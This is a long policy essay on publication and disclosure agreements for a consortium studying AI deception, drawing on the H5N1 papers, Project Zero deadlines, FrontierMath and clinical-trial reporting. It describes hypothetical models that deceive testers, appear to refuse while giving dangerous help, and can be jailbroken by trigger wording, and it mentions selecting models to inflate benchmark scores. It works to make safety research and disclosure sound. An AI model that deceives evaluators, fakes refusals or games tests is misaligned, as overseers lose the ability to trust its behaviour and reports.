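Suppose the deception team uses the 45-, 30- and 90-day periods in DESCA. It sends its draft on day 0 and plans to publish on day 45. Arden objects on day 30, the last day allowed, and asks for the full 90 days, which end on day 120. The paper is then 75 days late.

The template does not specify whether a revised draft needs a new notice. If it does, Arden can wait another 30 days, object to the revision and ask for another 90-day delay. Each round takes 120 days, so n rounds take 120 × n days. The table covers the case where the team sends each new draft on the day the previous delay ends.

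| Event | If the periods run once | If each draft restarts them |
|---|---|---|
| Team sends the first draft | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Arden objects | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| First delay ends | Day 120; the paper appears | Day 120; the team sends a second draft |
| Arden objects again | Not allowed | Day 150 |
| Second delay ends | | Day 240; the team sends a third draft |
| Arden objects a third time | | Day 270 |
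| Third delay ends | | Day 360; the paper appears |

AI companies can replace a model well within these periods. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. Each gap was shorter than the 120 days one objection can take. If a paper had been ready when Opus 4 appeared and then gone through three rounds, it would have come out in May 2026, after both later models.

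A few sentences can prevent the restarts:

> All periods start on the day the team sends its first draft, and a revised draft does not restart them. A member may object to new material within ten days, but that objection does not delay the rest of the paper.

The last sentence also protects Arden. Without it, the team could send a harmless first draft and add a confidential passage the day before publication.

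### Negative results, unfinished tests and dissent

A rule about when the team may publish does not require it to publish. If the tests of Calder's detection software find nothing, the researchers may prefer to work on a more exciting paper and never draft this one. The results would then go unpublished without Calder having to object.

Researchers, as well as sponsors, can hold back unwelcome findings. Rennie describes a survey of 2,100 life scientists at universities, in which 410 had delayed publishing results by more than six months. Of those, 28 per cent (about 115 people, or 5 per cent of everyone surveyed) said they did so partly to slow the spread of undesired results. The figures do not show whether the scientists or their sponsors wanted the delay, so the clause should both limit the members' objections and require the research team to report its results.

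The team can meet this duty with an appendix that lists every planned test and its outcome, including tests that found nothing. The appendix should also explain why any test is incomplete. Suppose Arden cuts off access after two of Brook's four sets of questions, and Arden's model deceived the tester 2 times in the first set and 3 times in the second. The team could truthfully report 5 deceptions in 200 questions, or 2.5 per cent, which is a quarter of the rate it would have found across all four sets. Readers need to know which sets are missing and who stopped the test.

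Authors may also disagree among themselves. A researcher who believes colleagues have softened a finding to please Arden should be able to attach a signed dissent or publish a separate analysis of the same results. Members can have a similar right to reply, as Knoll did when JAMA printed its letters. A company that thinks a study is flawed can make its case without stopping the paper. Each statement should name the writer's employer, since staff on loan from Arden could use a dissent to defend Arden's product.

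Confidentiality terms can make such a right useless. While the Synthroid paper remained unpublished, the American Thyroid Association debated whether to ask Knoll to release it. The members had not read the paper and so could not judge it, and the senior author stayed away partly because the contract forbade him to discuss it. The members narrowly voted against asking. Knoll provided more than 60 per cent of the association's commercial sponsorship, which may also have affected the vote. Researchers should therefore be free to disclose that a paper exists and that a member has objected to it, even before they can share the contents.

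### A model clause for the deception study

The clause below keeps the 60-day embargo that Arden, Brook and Calder might accept. The other periods are suggestions, and lawyers would need to adapt the wording to local law. Penalties for breaking the clause belong with the agreement's terms on money and ownership.

> 1. On day 0, the team will send its complete draft to every member.
> 2. A member may object in writing until day 20. A member that does not object by then agrees to publication.
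> 3. A member may object only to a passage that contains its confidential information, would prevent it from patenting an invention, or exposes a weakness that it is still repairing. Lost sales, embarrassment and disagreement with the findings are not grounds. A separate clause covers dangerous details.
> 4. The member must identify the passage, give evidence for its ground, and propose new wording that keeps the findings and figures.
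> 5. By day 30, an independent reviewer named in this agreement will decide whether the member has proved its ground and what the team must change or hold back. If the reviewer does not decide by then, the objection lapses.
> 6. The team will post the paper online on day 30, without any passage the reviewer has told it to hold back. It will post those passages by day 60, except for confidential information the reviewer has told it to remove.
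> 7. A revised draft does not restart these periods. A member may object to new material within ten days, and the reviewer will decide within a further ten. Neither step delays the rest of the paper.
> 8. The team will report the outcome of every planned test, including tests that found nothing or that it could not finish. If the study ends early, the team will send a draft within 60 days.
> 9. Any author or member may add a signed statement of disagreement by day 30. Any author may publish a separate analysis of the results after following this procedure.
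> 10. By signing, each member gives any approval that another clause requires for publication under this clause, and agrees not to sue an author for such a publication. Anyone may disclose that a draft exists and which members have objected.

The sixth paragraph requires the team to post the paper online because the team can't control how long a journal takes. JAMA took about seven months to accept Dong's paper, even though the company raised no further objection. The team can still submit the paper to a journal, but readers don't have to wait for the journal's decision.

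Suppose Arden objects on day 20 that Brook's fourth set is unrealistic, and says it has not finished repairing the weakness the set exposed. The reviewer rejects the first objection because disagreement with the method is not a permitted ground, but accepts the second only for the passage that shows exactly how to trigger the failures. On day 30 the team publishes the figure of 31 in 100, with Arden's criticism of the test beside it. The team publishes the instructions for triggering the failures on day 60, whether or not Arden has finished the repair.

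## Deciding when a result may be held back

The model clause leaves dangerous details to a separate procedure, because releasing them on a fixed date could help someone cause serious harm. But claiming danger is one of the easiest ways to hide an embarrassing finding. Outsiders can't test the claim without seeing the material, and few reviewers want to be blamed for ignoring a warning.

### Five grounds and how a member could misuse them

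A consortium can reasonably accept five grounds for holding something back: information hazards, unpatched vulnerabilities, personal data, trade secrets and state secrets.

Instructions that would get any model to explain how to make a nerve agent are an information hazard, which is a valid reason to hold them back. A member can misuse this reason by calling a whole paper dangerous when only a few lines are, or by treating alarm among its customers as a danger. The other members should ask what the passage would enable a reader to do that they couldn't do before.

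Publishing an unpatched vulnerability, a security flaw that the product's maker has not yet repaired, exposes the product's users to attack. But the maker also controls how long the repair takes, so if secrecy lasts until the repair is ready, Arden can keep a finding secret by assigning nobody to fix it.

Personal data in the models' written reasoning can justify removing names or whole transcripts, but not the rate of deception, since a figure such as 31 in 100 doesn't identify anyone.

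Trade secrets usually belong to a member's background, such as the internal design of Arden's model. Arden could claim a new trade secret after it sees the results. To reduce this risk, each member can list its secrets when it signs, and any member that adds one later should have to prove that it existed before the finding.

Claims that a result is a state secret are the hardest to check, because publishing a state secret is a crime in many countries. A 2009 American executive order forbids officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment, but people who can't read the material can't easily tell whether officials have obeyed. A company may also vaguely cite national security when no official has classified anything. The consortium should ask for a letter from the responsible official that identifies the classified passage.

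### Safety methods that also improve capabilities

Some research makes a model both safer and more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method to get models to do what people want, and it also made chatbots much easier to sell. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model without this training that had more than 100 times as many weights.

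Suppose Calder finds that using its detection software during training cuts a model's deception rate from 10 to 4 per cent and also makes the model better at programming. If Calder publishes the method, other laboratories can sell models that deceive less often. They can also build more powerful models sooner, perhaps before anyone knows how to control them. Calder might sincerely fear this, but it would also profit from keeping the method to itself.

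One useful test is whether Calder uses the method in its own products. If it does, withholding the result only keeps the improvement from its rivals. That might still slow the field a little, but Calder should have to show why the delay is worth more than reducing deception in everyone else's models. Its fear of speeding up the field is more believable if it has stopped using the method too. Nobody can reliably measure the benefit of either the delay or the reduced deception, so whoever decides will partly be guessing and should keep any restriction short.

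### A procedure for objections

As in the publication clause, the objecting member states its ground and marks the exact passage, and someone other than that member decides. A member that says a passage is dangerous must also explain how someone could use it to cause harm and say whether the same information is already public.

The decider then chooses the narrowest restriction that deals with the danger. Replacing a precise quantity with a general description may be enough. If not, the decider can remove a paragraph, delay its release, or let only approved people read it.

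Each restriction ends on a stated date unless the member proves again that publishing the result would be dangerous. Without an expiry date, a member that benefits from secrecy would have no reason to mention that the danger may have faded, for example because a company repaired its model or someone else published the same details.

If the decider misses the deadline, the passage can stay private for another 14 days while named substitutes decide. The usual rule in the publication clause would release it, which is too risky here because nobody can take back a dangerous recipe once it is online.

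### The H5N1 influenza papers

In autumn 2011 the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review two papers on H5N1 bird flu, a virus that rarely infects people but has killed roughly half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for flu in humans.

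NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the H5N1 studies settled an important question, whether the virus could evolve to spread among mammals. But the details might let someone build such a virus, so the board advised the journals to publish the findings without them and share them only with vetted experts. The advice was not binding, but CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back because of it.

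In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication. The researchers presented unpublished data there and then revised their papers. On 29 and 30 March the NSABB met again and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

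The majority thought the papers would not enable anyone to cause harm soon, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought that knowing the mutations might help people who monitor wild viruses, and that American secrecy could damage cooperation with countries where H5N1 circulates. But the altered viruses in Fouchier's paper seemed to the six dissenters about as lethal as the natural strain, and they doubted that monitoring programmes could use the data quickly.

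One board member, Michael Osterholm, complained in a leaked letter that officials had "designed" the meeting "to produce the outcome that occurred". According to Maher, in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, Osterholm objected that flu researchers with an interest in the decision had dominated the presentations, while nobody from front-line flu monitoring had attended. Officials had also decided beforehand that redaction was too difficult, so the board had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The board, including the dissenters, said there was a critical need for a way to give controlled access to sensitive findings.

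*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Supporters of publication hold that the world needed to know which mutations to watch for, while critics hold that the benefits were speculative and the release irreversible. Nobody is publicly known to have used the papers to cause harm, but this doesn't show that publication was safe. If it had created a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year, the chance of fourteen years without one would still be about 87 per cent (0.99¹⁴). The promised benefits are also uncertain. Maher cites a *Nature* analysis suggesting that monitoring programmes needed other support before they could use such data.

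The two sides did agree that review had come too late. The NSABB wanted institutions to identify dangerous research early, rather than when a manuscript was ready. The deception team can do this by listing, before the first test, the kinds of findings that would need review.

### Who should decide

| Decider | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The consortium's board | Knows the study and can meet quickly | Directors may share the objecting member's interests |
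| An outside panel | Has nothing to gain from the decision, if the members choose it well | May lack expertise or access to secret information |
| A government body | Can read classified material and enforce its decision | May protect the government's interests, and is hard to overrule |

An outside panel is usually the best choice, but the NSABB shows that outsiders can have interests too. The people who understood the H5N1 experiments best included scientists who wanted to do more of them. The members can appoint a panel of, say, two AI specialists, a security specialist, a lawyer and someone who works with the people at risk, none of them paid by a member. They should appoint it before a dispute arises, and neither Arden nor the research team should choose which experts the panel hears.

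When a panel is divided, the voting rule determines whether a result is published. A 12-to-6 vote for publication would have released Fouchier's paper under a rule requiring two-thirds to publish, but not under one requiring three-quarters. A consortium that wants publication to be the default should set the number of votes needed to withhold a result, rather than to publish it.

Governments have legal powers that a panel lacks. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publishing, regardless of what the American board advised. According to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), Anthropic disabled two models in June 2026 after a government order that came three days after the company had released one of them to vetted security specialists. A consortium can't contract out of such laws, but it can limit the government's role to deciding whether a passage is a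 state secret and leave every other ground for withholding to the panel.

### Releasing a paper in tiers

At least one biology paper now has the controlled access that the NSABB lacked in 2012. *When AI Meets Biology* describes how Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign harmful proteins such as ricin. The new versions got past the screening software that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders. The team worked confidentially with suppliers and others for ten months to improve screening, and delayed publication until many of them had adopted the improvements.

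When *Science* published the paper in October 2025, the team gave the sensitive data and code to a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. Researchers requesting access must give their name, employer and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The material is sorted into tiers by how dangerous it is, and successful applicants sign an agreement that may require confidentiality. Microsoft also paid for an endowment to keep the system running, and the rules allow for declassification and for another organisation to take over. This is Microsoft's own account, and it doesn't include how many requests the committee has granted or how long applicants wait.

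NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, applies the same principle to software, with tighter access for riskier tools. For the deception study, three tiers would probably be enough:

| Who | What they receive | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Named, vetted staff of the members | Full results, including dangerous details | Use for repairs and safety research only |
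| Qualified outside researchers | Methods and the data needed to check them | Approval by the neutral holder within 30 days |
| The public | Findings, figures and a notice that something is missing and why | None |

The notice lets journalists and other researchers ask why a restriction has lasted so long.

Tiers can fail if too much stays in the top one. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave partner organisations a model that finds software flaws, and at first required them to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic changed the terms in May 2026, so partners may now share findings with regulators, software maintainers or the public if they follow responsible disclosure standards. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that regulators had privately pressed for such a change because the programme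 excluded most financial supervisors.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's brief says

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief mainly covers what rival laboratories may tell each other, which is equivalent to the top tier. Under the Forum's agreement, a company that receives sensitive information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as repairing its own systems, testing models or planning for incidents.

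These limits on use may reassure a company that a rival won't use the company's warning to improve its own product. They work better for jailbreaks than for Calder's training method, because a laboratory that used the method to reduce deception would also get the improvement in programming.

The brief recommends deciding in advance who needs which information, because vague rules can flood people with irrelevant warnings or leave an important one unread when nobody is responsible for receiving it. It also advises against an exchange where sharing a warning triggers a legal duty to report to a regulator, since companies would then share less. Very short reporting deadlines, it warns, can produce unreliable reports if they are set as though a company has already found the cause.

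The brief is little help in a dispute like Arden's because it proposes neither a deadline for companies to share findings nor anyone to decide whether a finding is too sensitive. A consortium that adopts the Forum's categories and limits on use would still have to add both.

### Fixed deadlines for software flaws

Computer security offers the best evidence on deadlines. For over a decade, some Google researchers who found flaws in other companies' software let those companies choose the publication date. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019), the Google team that now looks for such flaws. The team instead gave each company 90 days to release a fix and published the technical details if the company missed the deadline.

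By July 2025, Project Zero had applied the deadline to 2,131 flaws and published 95 without a repair, so companies had met the deadline in 95.5 per cent of cases. It had granted extensions in 10 of 2,103 cases. These are the team's own figures, and repairs might have become faster without the deadline. But one company's responses became 40 per cent faster over seven years, and another company doubled the frequency of its security updates in response to the policy.

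In July 2025 Project Zero also began to announce each report within about a week. The notice includes the company, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). For example, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a flaw in Apple's macOS that the team reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. A consortium could publish a similar list of restricted results so that a member could not hide a finding's existence.

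Google Project Zero shortened its disclosure timetable in November 2026. Since 2021, it had waited an extra 30 days after a timely repair so that people could install the update. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that the team will now publish 90 days after reporting a bug, whether or not it has been fixed. This period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

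Silvanovich (2026) argues in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers can use language models to find an undisclosed flaw independently, or to work out what it was from the repair. If the chance that someone else finds a flaw in any month is r, the chance that it stays secret for m months is (1 − r)ᵐ. The chance that it stays secret for three months is about 86 per cent when r is 5 per cent, and about 22 per cent when r is 40 per cent. These rates are invented, but The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher who reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that ten people had reported it in the previous six weeks.

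Project Zero also wanted fewer arguments with companies about whether a flaw counted as fixed, which had been common. The new date does not depend on whether the flaw is fixed. Arden and the deception team could have the same argument about a repair that reduces failures from 31 to 4.

Shorter deadlines have drawbacks. Companies told Project Zero that they might have to fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones, and that companies with no hope of meeting a deadline might stop trying. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warns in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that software maintainers may burn out and give up. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, about one in eight, though some of the reports were recent.

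Other companies have made different choices. From January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. A maintainer who is making progress may get 14 more days. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left the date open by default.

### Flaws that nobody can patch

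A deadline works for software because the company can usually repair the flaw and send everyone an update. Some flaws in AI models are harder to fix. Once a company lets people download a model's weights, it can't recall or update the copies. Even if the model runs only on the company's own machines, there may be no single faulty line to correct, and more training may only make the bad behaviour rarer.

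One weakness can also affect many companies' models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of text that bypassed the safeguards of models anyone could download, and many of the same strings worked on commercial chatbots. If one company had fixed its model, the other companies' users would still have been unprotected. If a paper contains a model's instructions for making a weapon, those instructions stay dangerous even after the company has fixed the model.

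A consortium should therefore set a fixed date for publishing that a flaw exists, which models have it and how often it appears. Details that would remain dangerous should get a new decision on that date instead of being released automatically. Arden would have to prove that the flaw can't be repaired, because otherwise it could claim that every weakness is permanent.

### Ten harmless pages and one harmful page

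Suppose the deception team finds that all three models can be made to give dangerous help while appearing to refuse. The first ten pages of its draft cover how to test for this and how often each model did it. The eleventh contains the wording that triggers the behaviour, an explanation of why it works, and the models' answers, which include instructions for disabling a water plant's safety controls.

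On day 12 Arden objects to all eleven pages as an information hazard. The panel asks which passages are hazardous, and on day 16 Arden marks page eleven and one sentence on page four. The panel then gives the first ten pages to two outside specialists, who spend a week trying to work out the trigger. They fail, but report that the sentence on page four was their best clue.

On day 30 the panel replaces that sentence with a general description and restricts page eleven for 90 days. Vetted staff at Arden, Brook and Calder receive the full page so that they can start repairs. Qualified researchers may apply for the wording but not for the instructions about water plants. The team posts the ten pages that day with this notice:

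> We have held back one page, which contains wording that makes the tested models give instructions for a dangerous attack. Its absence does not change any figure in this paper. Arden asked for the restriction, and an outside panel approved it. The restriction ends on day 120 unless the panel renews it.

By day 120 Arden and Brook have repaired their models, and Arden does not ask for a renewal. Calder asks for one because it has let people download its model, and the wording still works on their copies. The panel releases the explanation of why the trigger works, which the specialists now judge harmless by itself, and restricts the wording and the answers until day 210. The team updates the notice to name Calder as the member that asked for more time.

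## Using money, ownership and monitoring to secure release

Calder asked for more time before its restriction expired. A member that lets a date pass without asking may face no consequence unless the agreement provides one. A funder can impose one by withholding money, but funding can also give the funder control over the research.

### How OpenAI's funding affected FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses to measure AI models. Epoch announced it in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI presented its o3 model and reported that it had solved just over 25 per cent of the problems, while earlier models such as GPT-4 had solved less than 2 per cent, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch first publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support that day.

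The acknowledgement left out the most important terms, which Epoch explained the following month in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and all but 50 of the solutions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly, which it requested before the November announcement but received only ahead of the o3 launch.

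Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems knew none of this. In the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a contractor complained that contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing problems by email, then learned that an AI company might have the answers. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the contract had barred Epoch from naming its funder and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. But Epoch later said it could have told contributors that an AI company was paying, so the contract only partly explains why they were not told.

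OpenAI's access to the problems matters even if it never trained a model on them. A company could build ten versions of a model, test each on the problems and keep the one with the best score. That score would probably overstate how well the model handles new problems. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally promised not to train on the material, but several commenters on the post pointed out that such a promise would not rule out selecting a model this way.

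OpenAI has the questions but not the solutions for 50 of the problems. This holdout set offers a partial check on whether access has raised a model's score. Suppose a model solves 60 of the other 250 problems, or 24 per cent, but only 5 of the 50. A model that could really solve 24 per cent of such problems would get 5 or fewer right only about once in 100 attempts, so the gap would suggest that access had raised the score. The check works only if the two sets are equally hard, and OpenAI could still pay mathematicians to solve the 50.

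Epoch had not finished the holdout set when OpenAI announced its score. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score was genuine but said he could not vouch for it. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which solved about 10 per cent of the problems. The lower figure does not prove cheating, because the public version differed from the one OpenAI had demonstrated and Epoch had changed the problem set.

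OpenAI gained a test that it could run as often as it liked and its rivals could not, and it controlled when the public learned of the arrangement. Nobody has shown that OpenAI chose problems to favor its model or stopped Epoch from publishing a bad score, so capture is unproven. Epoch has since promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly.

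The deception study could have the same problem if Arden paid for Brook's fourth set of test situations and received a copy. Arden could adjust its model until it passed those 100 situations, without making it any more honest in others. The agreement should therefore name every funder from the first day, keep the tests secret from any company whose model the team will test, and bar funders from owning the tests.

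### Milestones, repayment and pooled funds

A funder can pay in stages, releasing each payment when the team reaches a milestone. Each milestone should be checkable by an outsider, such as depositing all 400 answers in the archive. A vague milestone such as "satisfactory progress" would let the funder refuse payment because it disliked the early findings.

The agreement can also require a member to repay money if it never delivers its results. Repayment is hard to enforce because a university may have already spent the grant on salaries, and a court case could cost more than the grant. A holdback avoids this problem because the funder still has the money.

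To limit any one donor's influence, several donors can pool their money and let people who do not work for them choose the projects. The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute set up to fund research on keeping AI systems under human control, comes close to this design. According to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*, the fund totals £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth. The first round funded 60 projects in eight countries.

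OpenAI said its contribution would not influence which projects the fund chose, according to a news summary by Particle News. However, the first-round rules, which predate OpenAI's gift, allowed each funder to score applications by its own criteria before a panel made the final assessment, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. A donor could therefore favour projects that were unlikely to embarrass it. Changing that rule would make OpenAI's promise easier to believe.

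The Alignment Project pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they submit reports on their milestones, and it requires a final report on the findings. In exceptional cases it may make one advance payment, which helps a small group that cannot cover a month's salaries. Successful applicants to the first round had one week to sign a non-negotiable standard agreement.

The UK AI Security Institute scores proposals partly on how applicants plan to share their findings, but its guide doesn't set a publication date or specify who owns the results. The Institute leaves the detailed terms to the funding agreement and warns that other funders may use different ones. Two teams in the same programme could have different rights to publish, so applicants should compare the agreements before applying.

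The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, now manages the AI Safety Fund's grants for research that may criticise those companies' models. The Forum's founding members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and several charities set up the fund with more than $10 million in late 2023. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first. The Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

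This does not show that the companies steer the grants. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025), the latest grantees were chosen from more than 100 proposals after a rigorous review. But the Forum does not appear to have published the fund's terms on publication and ownership, so outsiders can't tell whether a grantee needs anyone's consent to release a finding.

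### Licences and the Structural Genomics Consortium's no-patent rule

Ownership terms can remove some reasons for secrecy. The Structural Genomics Consortium, a charity funded by drug companies, governments and other charities, has worked out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins since the early 2000s. It puts the shapes in a public database, does not patent its results, and gives its sponsors no early access.

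Companies still pay because they can nominate proteins for study, and the consortium keeps the nominations confidential so that rivals do not learn which diseases each company is interested in. A company may also patent drugs it later develops using the published protein shapes. The sponsors therefore influence what is studied but gain nothing by delaying the results.

The same rule would suit Calder's detection methods. If nobody may patent the joint results, a member can't ask for a delay in order to file a patent. The rule would do less to secure the release of Arden's 31 failures, because Arden does not want to patent them. A protein's shape rarely reflects badly on the company that asked for it, so we can learn little from the consortium's record about how sponsors behave when a result could hurt their sales.

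A consortium that wants to keep patents can still license the results to every member when the members sign the consortium agreement. AI Forge, a planned American programme for university research on AI safety, expects participants to share intellectual property, preferably through open-source licences, according to the grants listing Granted AI. The licence should cover publication as well as use, and it should be irrevocable so that a member can't cancel it just before a paper is due.

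### What a 20 per cent holdback can and cannot do

Suppose the Dunmore Trust grants 1 million to a university group and holds back 20 per cent, or 200,000, until the group deposits its results. The group could gain 60,000 by delaying the deposit for six months and moving its staff to another paid project.

If the Trust pays the 200,000 whenever the results arrive, a six-month delay costs the group only the use of the money. At 8 per cent annual interest, that is 200,000 × 0.08 × 0.5, or 8,000, and the group does better by delaying. If the group loses the whole holdback for being late, delay costs it 200,000 and it has good reason to deliver on time.

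A group that loses the whole holdback on the first late day has no more money at stake if it delays further. The Trust can avoid this by reducing the holdback by a sixth, about 33,300, for each month of delay, so that each extra month costs the group more than the 10,000 it gains. The Trust should pause the reductions while an approved objection or a member's missing input is holding up the work, so that it doesn't punish the researchers for someone else's delay.

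The sums are very different for Arden. If its model earns 100 million a month and news of the 31 failures would cut this by 2 per cent, a six-month delay would save it 12 million in sales.

| | University group | Arden |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a six-month delay | 60,000 | 12 million |
| Loss if the funder pays late | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Loss if the funder keeps the holdback | 200,000 | 200,000 |
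| Holdback as a share of the gain | 333 per cent | 1.7 per cent |

Even the whole grant would cover only a twelfth of Arden's gain. Ignoring the value of future cooperation, a deposit that Arden had only a 50 per cent chance of losing would have to be 24 million, twice the gain. Arden might also be paying into the consortium rather than receiving a grant, and then the Trust would have nothing to withhold.

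A large holdback can also keep out the members that need the money most. A small charity may not have 200,000 to cover its costs while it waits, whereas the sum would matter little to Arden. The Trust could base the percentage on what each member can afford and use other penalties for the laboratories.

### Why loss of access may work better

Large companies can usually replace a grant but may not be able to replace what the other members know. Social Science One's funders set Facebook a deadline and threatened to withdraw their support, but Facebook still missed it. Arden might respond differently if it stood to lose Brook's test situations, Calder's software and early news of weaknesses in all three models.

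Medical journals provide some evidence that making access conditional can change behaviour. In 2004 a group of leading journals announced that they would refuse papers on clinical trials unless the trials had been entered in a public register. Trials already under way had until September 2005 to register. Deborah Zarin and colleagues counted 13,153 trials on the American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in May 2005 and 22,714 in October, an increase of 73 per cent. Large drug companies wanted their trials in those journals and could not easily buy a substitute.

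Registering a trial takes little effort, though, and does not require a company to reveal a bad result. Arden may decide that hiding 31 failures is worth losing a year of Calder's software. The threat also weakens if Arden can get the same information elsewhere, such as through the Frontier Model Forum.

A suspended member can lose access to new data, tools and drafts, but the consortium should keep sending it urgent warnings. If Brook discovers that a short phrase makes every model give dangerous instructions while Arden is suspended, withholding that warning from Arden would leave its customers exposed.

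### A study register, a list of overdue results and an audit

These penalties work only if someone notices that a result is missing. Readers can spot a missing result from a study register if its entries are specific. For the deception study, the entry should name the three models, each of Brook's four sets of test situations, the due date for results and the person responsible. If the entry mentioned only "tests of deception", the team could drop the fourth set without readers noticing.

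If a plan is too sensitive to publish at the start, the team can instead publish a hash of it, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from the document. Changing one word of the plan would produce a different hash, and nobody can practically recover the text from the hash. When the team releases the plan, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the team did not rewrite it after seeing the results.

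The register can automatically produce a public list of overdue results. The list needs only the study, the due date and the late member's name. It should separate approved delays from unexplained ones, so that a member fixing a dangerous flaw is not mistaken for one that has stopped responding.

The register cannot reveal a test that nobody entered, so the members also need an audit. Suppose Arden's staff ran 40 batches of questions and left 4 out of the archive. An auditor who checks 10 of the 40 at random will miss all four with probability

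(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37),

which is about 0.30. The chance of finding at least one is therefore about 70 per cent, and it rises to about 95 per cent if the auditor checks 20. The auditor must draw the sample from a complete list, such as the automatic record of every use of the machines. If Arden supplies the list, it can leave out the same four batches.

### The test case of American clinical trials

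Since 2007, American law has required sponsors of certain clinical trials to register them and to submit results to ClinicalTrials.gov within one year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. Clearer rules took effect in 2017, and the first results under them were due in January 2018. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), examined all 4,209 trials they could identify with results due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 1,722 trials (40.9 per cent) on time and for 2,686 (63.8 per cent) when late reports are included, leaving 1,523 without results on the register. The on-time share had not improved since July 2018.

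The study did not check journals, where some of the missing results may have appeared, but the law requires results on the register even if they are published elsewhere. The study also relied on sponsors to enter correct dates, though sponsors are responsible for the accuracy of their entries.

After allowing for other differences between trials, DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-government sponsors outside industry. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest rate of on-time reporting, at 31.4 per cent. Sponsors with many trials did much better than those with few, perhaps because they had staff whose job was to file results. However, overdue company trials were more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported. Some companies may have been hiding those results, though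 the study could not establish their motives.

DeVito and colleagues found no public record of any enforcement under the new rules, though they estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines. The law was therefore a test of what happens when sponsors face a register and a deadline but have little reason to fear the penalty.

The FDA has become somewhat more active since then. It first sends a private warning, called a pre-notice. If the sponsor does not correct the problem, the agency may issue a public notice of noncompliance, and the sponsor then has 30 days before it can be fined. By August 2021, more than 90 per cent of the first 57 recipients of pre-notices had reported the missing information. Those who submitted missing results typically took about three weeks. These sponsors evidently could have reported sooner, but the FDA chose whom to warn, so others might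 respond less readily.

The FDA has sent few such warnings. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, count 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight notices since 2021. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of notices showed no fines against the eight recipients. When a campaign group petitioned for more fines, the agency refused but agreed to publish its pre-notices, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

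In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. Its own analysis found no results for 29.6 per cent of the trials that the law very probably covers (FDA, 2026), compared with 36.2 per cent in the 2020 study. Reporting may have improved, but the two analyses selected trials differently, so the comparison is rough. The maximum fine has risen to $15,107 a day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors*. If the FDA imposed that fine for a year's delay, it would come to about $5.5 million.

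The head of the FDA accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers who write for the industry the FDA regulates, think most failures have more ordinary causes, such as missed deadlines, staff who leave and confusion over who should file. Each explanation may be right for some trials. A consortium can address such lapses with little effort by naming a deputy for each responsible person and sending a reminder 30 days before the due date. Members that still don't report are more likely to need a penalty.

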